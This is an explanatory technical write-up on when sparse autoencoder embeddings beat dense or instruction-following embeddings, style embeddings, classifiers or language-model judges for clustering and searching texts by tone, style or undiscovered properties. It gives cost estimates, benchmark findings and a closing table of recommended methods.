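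## When is a sparse autoencoder embedding a better choice than the alternatives?

Someone who wants to sort texts by tone could also instruct an embedding model to focus on tone, train a classifier or have a language model read every text. The best choice depends mostly on whether they can already name the property they want to sort by, and on how many other properties they will want to sort by later.

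### What a dense embedding retains

Jiang and colleagues found that some latents are much harder than others to predict from dense embeddings of chatbot responses. They trained a classifier for each latent on 8,000 responses and tested it on another 2,000.

Because a random ranking already gets an average precision (AP) of about f, the share of responses on which the latent is active, they rescaled the scores:

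normalised AP = (AP − f) / (1 − f)

This score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. A latent active on 10% of responses needs an AP of 0.55 to score 0.5, and one active on 2% needs 0.51.

Here are some latents from the most and least predictable tenths, grouped by how common they are:

| Share of responses | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6–2.2% | Introducing a contrasting idea | Colours in code or styling |
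| 6.2–8.8% | Silver, copper or bronze | A model's ability to use a particular language |
| 12.5–17.7% | Conditional or hypothetical statements | Phrases that elaborate on an idea or example |

Contrasts and conditionals are ways of arguing, so a dense embedding retains some information about how a text reasons. Bad latents don't seem to explain the low scores, because when Jiang and colleagues relabelled samples from both extremes, the labels predicted activations about equally well. Too few training examples might explain some of the low scores, since a latent in the first row had only about 130 to 175 positive ones.

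A classifier can score well on a property that has little effect on cosine similarity. Luo and Chatziafratis found that a simple classifier could identify the country of a news article from ordinary embeddings with 94–96% accuracy, although the embeddings didn't cluster well by country. A classifier or an instruction may be enough to bring out a property that is present but outweighed by others, but if the embedding has lost the property, a model has to read the text again.

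### What each method costs

Take a collection of 10,000 texts with 500 tokens each, or five million tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. This gives the following rough costs for clustering the collection by ten properties, one after another:

| Method | Operations per token | Readings of the collection |
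|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 billion | 1 |
| Dense embedding, 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 1 |
| The same models with instructions | As above | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B up to layer 50, plus the SAE | 89 billion | 1 |
| Language model as judge | Depends on the model | 10 |

A dense embedding model reads each text once and gives only one fixed notion of similarity. An instruction-following model has to embed every text again for each new clustering request. For search, the instruction usually goes only on the query, so the stored document vectors can be reused.

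By this estimate, the Llama reader needs over five times as much computation as the larger embedding model and over 70 times as much as the smaller one. Jiang and colleagues also list the amount of computation SAEs require as a limitation. But a smaller reader, Gemma 2 2B with an SAE, needs under 6 billion operations per token, which is fewer than the larger embedding model needs.

Storage matters less in this choice. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, two bytes identify each active latent and two more can store its strength. A document with 1,000 active latents therefore takes about 4 kilobytes, compared with 12 kilobytes for a dense vector of 3,072 32-bit numbers.

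An SAE embedding is cheaper than a judging model once the judge would need more than r/j passes over the collection, where r is the cost per token of the SAE's reader model and j is that of the judge. But a judge can check several properties in one pass, as in Jiang and colleagues' retrieval benchmark, so ten properties named in advance may need only one pass. The SAE embedding saves the most when each result suggests the next property to look for, because the judge would then need a new pass each time.

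If the existing labels don't suit the collection, relabelling the latents takes additional tokens. In one comparison of two chatbots, Jiang and colleagues used 360,000 tokens to relabel up to 200 latents and summarise the results, or about 1,800 tokens per latent if they relabelled all 200. At that rate, relabelling the whole dictionary would take about 118 million tokens, compared with five million to read the collection.

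Their claim that SAEs cost two to eight times less than language models comes from a different task, describing how collections differ:

| Comparison | SAE | Two language-model methods |
|---|---|---|
| Several chatbots | 3.5 million tokens | 25.3 and 27.5 million |
| Two chatbots | 0.7 million | 1.7 and 1.3 million |
| One chatbot with and without an added instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 and 13.3 million |

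SAE embeddings reduce token use most when comparing several chatbots, because they can be reused, while the other methods have to process the responses again for each comparison. The token totals count a token read by Llama 3.3 70B the same as one read by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't translate directly into money. They also aren't evidence of a similar reduction in clustering or search.

### Newer instruction-following embeddings

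Current embedding models such as Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B follow some requests about tone much better than the older Instructor-Large, which grouped the GSM8K solutions by subject.

Luo and Chatziafratis also found a way to make ordinary embedding models follow requests without any training. In their method, Attention Relay, a language model reads a text and then a question, such as "What does the customer feel?" At the point where it would start to answer, its attention to each token of the text gives that token a weight w. The embedding model then multiplies its own weight r for the token by w:

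r′ ∝ r × w

Many embedding models average all tokens equally. If each word is one token, each word in "The refund is late and I am furious" would contribute an eighth of the average. If the average were instead weighted by the language model's attention, and "furious" received half of that attention, it would contribute half.

On their test with customer messages, this raised the scores of five embedding models from 100, the score for ignoring the question, to between 125 and 158. Those scores are still well below Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's 190.

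Attention Relay works best when particular words express the property. For four of the five models, it improved the clustering of news by country two to six times more for articles that named the country than for those that only implied it. It might therefore work well for hedging, which often involves words like "perhaps", and less well for sarcasm, which may not depend on any one word. SAE latents could do better on sarcasm because they can respond to the context of a whole passage, but this needs a direct test.

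Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Prompt Should Do More* that instructions to embedding models can be unreliable. They instructed models to find the answer to a question, then added a paraphrase of each question to the texts being searched. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first 72.4% of the time without the paraphrases and 1.4% of the time with them. It mostly returned the paraphrase, which is closer to the question in meaning but doesn't answer it. In a similar test on translation, two of eight models were almost unaffected, while the other six did much worse.

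Training can partly fix this. When Myntti and colleagues included paraphrases as wrong answers during training, the 1.4% rose to 47.0%. They tested question answering and translation but not style. An equivalent test for tone would give the model a hedged message about a refund, ask for messages with the same tone, and include an unhedged message about the same refund as a wrong answer.

*Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) reduces the computation needed for each new request by using a language model to summarise only a random sample of about 3,000 texts, according to the user's instruction. It then clusters the summaries into categories that guide a transformation of existing embeddings. In a collection of a million texts, the sample is only 0.3% of the total, so a rare tone may not appear often enough to get a category.

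### Embeddings trained for style

For writing style as a whole, a specialised embedding is a strong alternative. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured how well clusters matched known stylistic categories, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (a perfect match). STAR, a model trained to recognise authors, scored 25.9, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 2.7. Even STAR's score is low, so style is still hard to cluster.

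A specialised embedding can also beat a much larger language model. In a small test of finding texts by the same author, the style embedding LUAR-CRUD ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. LUAR-CRUD used less than 1/750 of the computation.

Embeddings with readable dimensions may be less accurate. LISA, a style embedding designed to be interpretable, scored 40.3 overall on the benchmark, about ten points below the best style embeddings. LISA isn't an SAE, so this doesn't show that SAE embeddings would have the same problem.

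*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports that embeddings reliably capture authors' styles in French literary texts, and that traces of those styles remain after language models rewrite the texts. These findings are consistent with the low scores for general-purpose embeddings, because an embedding can retain an author's style and still give more weight to subject.

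### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

If the user has labelled examples of a property, a classifier can learn which parts of a representation predict it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE latents help with this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness, using the language model Gemma 2 9B to process the texts.

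For each task, they trained classifiers on the raw activations at the last token, using five standard methods. They also trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes. They then used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without. An SAE classifier was the best option on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAEs slightly reduced average performance on new texts.

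SAEs brought no average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class much rarer than the other, or deliberately mislabeled some examples. An improvement was plausible because a few relevant latents could protect a classifier from learning noise when data is scarce or poor.

Using only the last token may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since SAE embeddings usually combine activations from the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum across tokens, SAE classifiers won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But their share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also combine tokens, using learned attention weights. SAEs may have done better in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* because the ordinary classifiers there used only one token.

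Relying on a single latent is risky. A latent labelled as mentions of living rooms identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was not active at all on the French translation, and a classifier that used it did much worse on French texts.

A user without labelled examples can have a language model create them. For the collection of 10,000 texts, the model could label 1,000, which is a tenth of the reading needed to judge them all, and a classifier trained on dense embeddings could label the rest. This should work well for a common property that the embeddings retain, but for a property found in one text in 500, the sample would contain only about two positive examples.

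### Known and unknown properties

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these negative results don't make SAEs useless, because those results concern properties the researcher names beforehand. They think SAEs are better suited to finding properties the researcher can't name yet. The group includes all three people who wrote the theory of atomic features.

A property can be unknown in this sense even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher studying why some headlines attract more clicks may understand surprise without knowing that it explains the difference. In one study, researchers trained an SAE on dense embeddings of texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome such as clicks, and turned their labels into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses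 as more helpful.

Imperfect latents also do less harm when they are used to generate hypotheses. If a latent leads a user to suspect that surprise matters, a person or language model can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. But if the user relies on the latent to find every surprising headline, each one it misses is an error in the final result.

There is good evidence for this division, but also some against it. Peng and colleagues themselves mention growing evidence that SAEs can be useful for known properties, especially when cost matters. Language models can also discover unknown properties. Jiang and colleagues treated known differences between collections as unknown and tried to find them. The SAE scored 0.75 out of 1 on film genres and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78, even though it gave only one description and the SAE got credit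 for the best match among five latents.

SAEs did better than a language model at finding the unusual combinations of properties hidden among documents from the Pile. Llama's SAE recovered the combinations, while the language model's results changed with the order of the texts.

Selecting texts by a named tone or style falls between searching for a known property and discovering unknown ones. When users search for hedged answers, they have named the exact property, so a classifier or a judging model is a strong alternative. If they instead ask to group solutions by reasoning style, they have named only the aspect, and the groups are still unknown. Filtering the latents to those relevant to that aspect depends on accurate labels, as in a search for a known property. But comparing the latents active in each group can reveal a distinction that the user didn't think of.

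This fits the results of targeted clustering. The SAE failed to recover fixed sentiment and emotion labels for tweets, but it found unexpected differences in how the GSM8K solutions present their steps. A current instruction-following embedding might find those differences too, so it is worth trying one on a sample before paying for a large reader model.

| Situation | Method the evidence favours |
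|---|---|
| Searching or grouping by subject | Dense embedding |
| Finding texts by the same author | Embedding trained for style |
| Detecting a known property, with labelled examples | Classifier on dense embeddings or model activations |
| Finding examples of a known property, without labels | SAE and dense searches combined, with a language model reordering the results |
| Comparing texts by a known aspect, such as emotion or intent | Current instruction-following embedding |
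| Grouping by a named aspect whose groups are unknown | SAE embedding with filtered latents, checked against an instruction-following embedding |
| Looking for unknown differences among many collections | SAE embedding, followed by a direct check of each finding |
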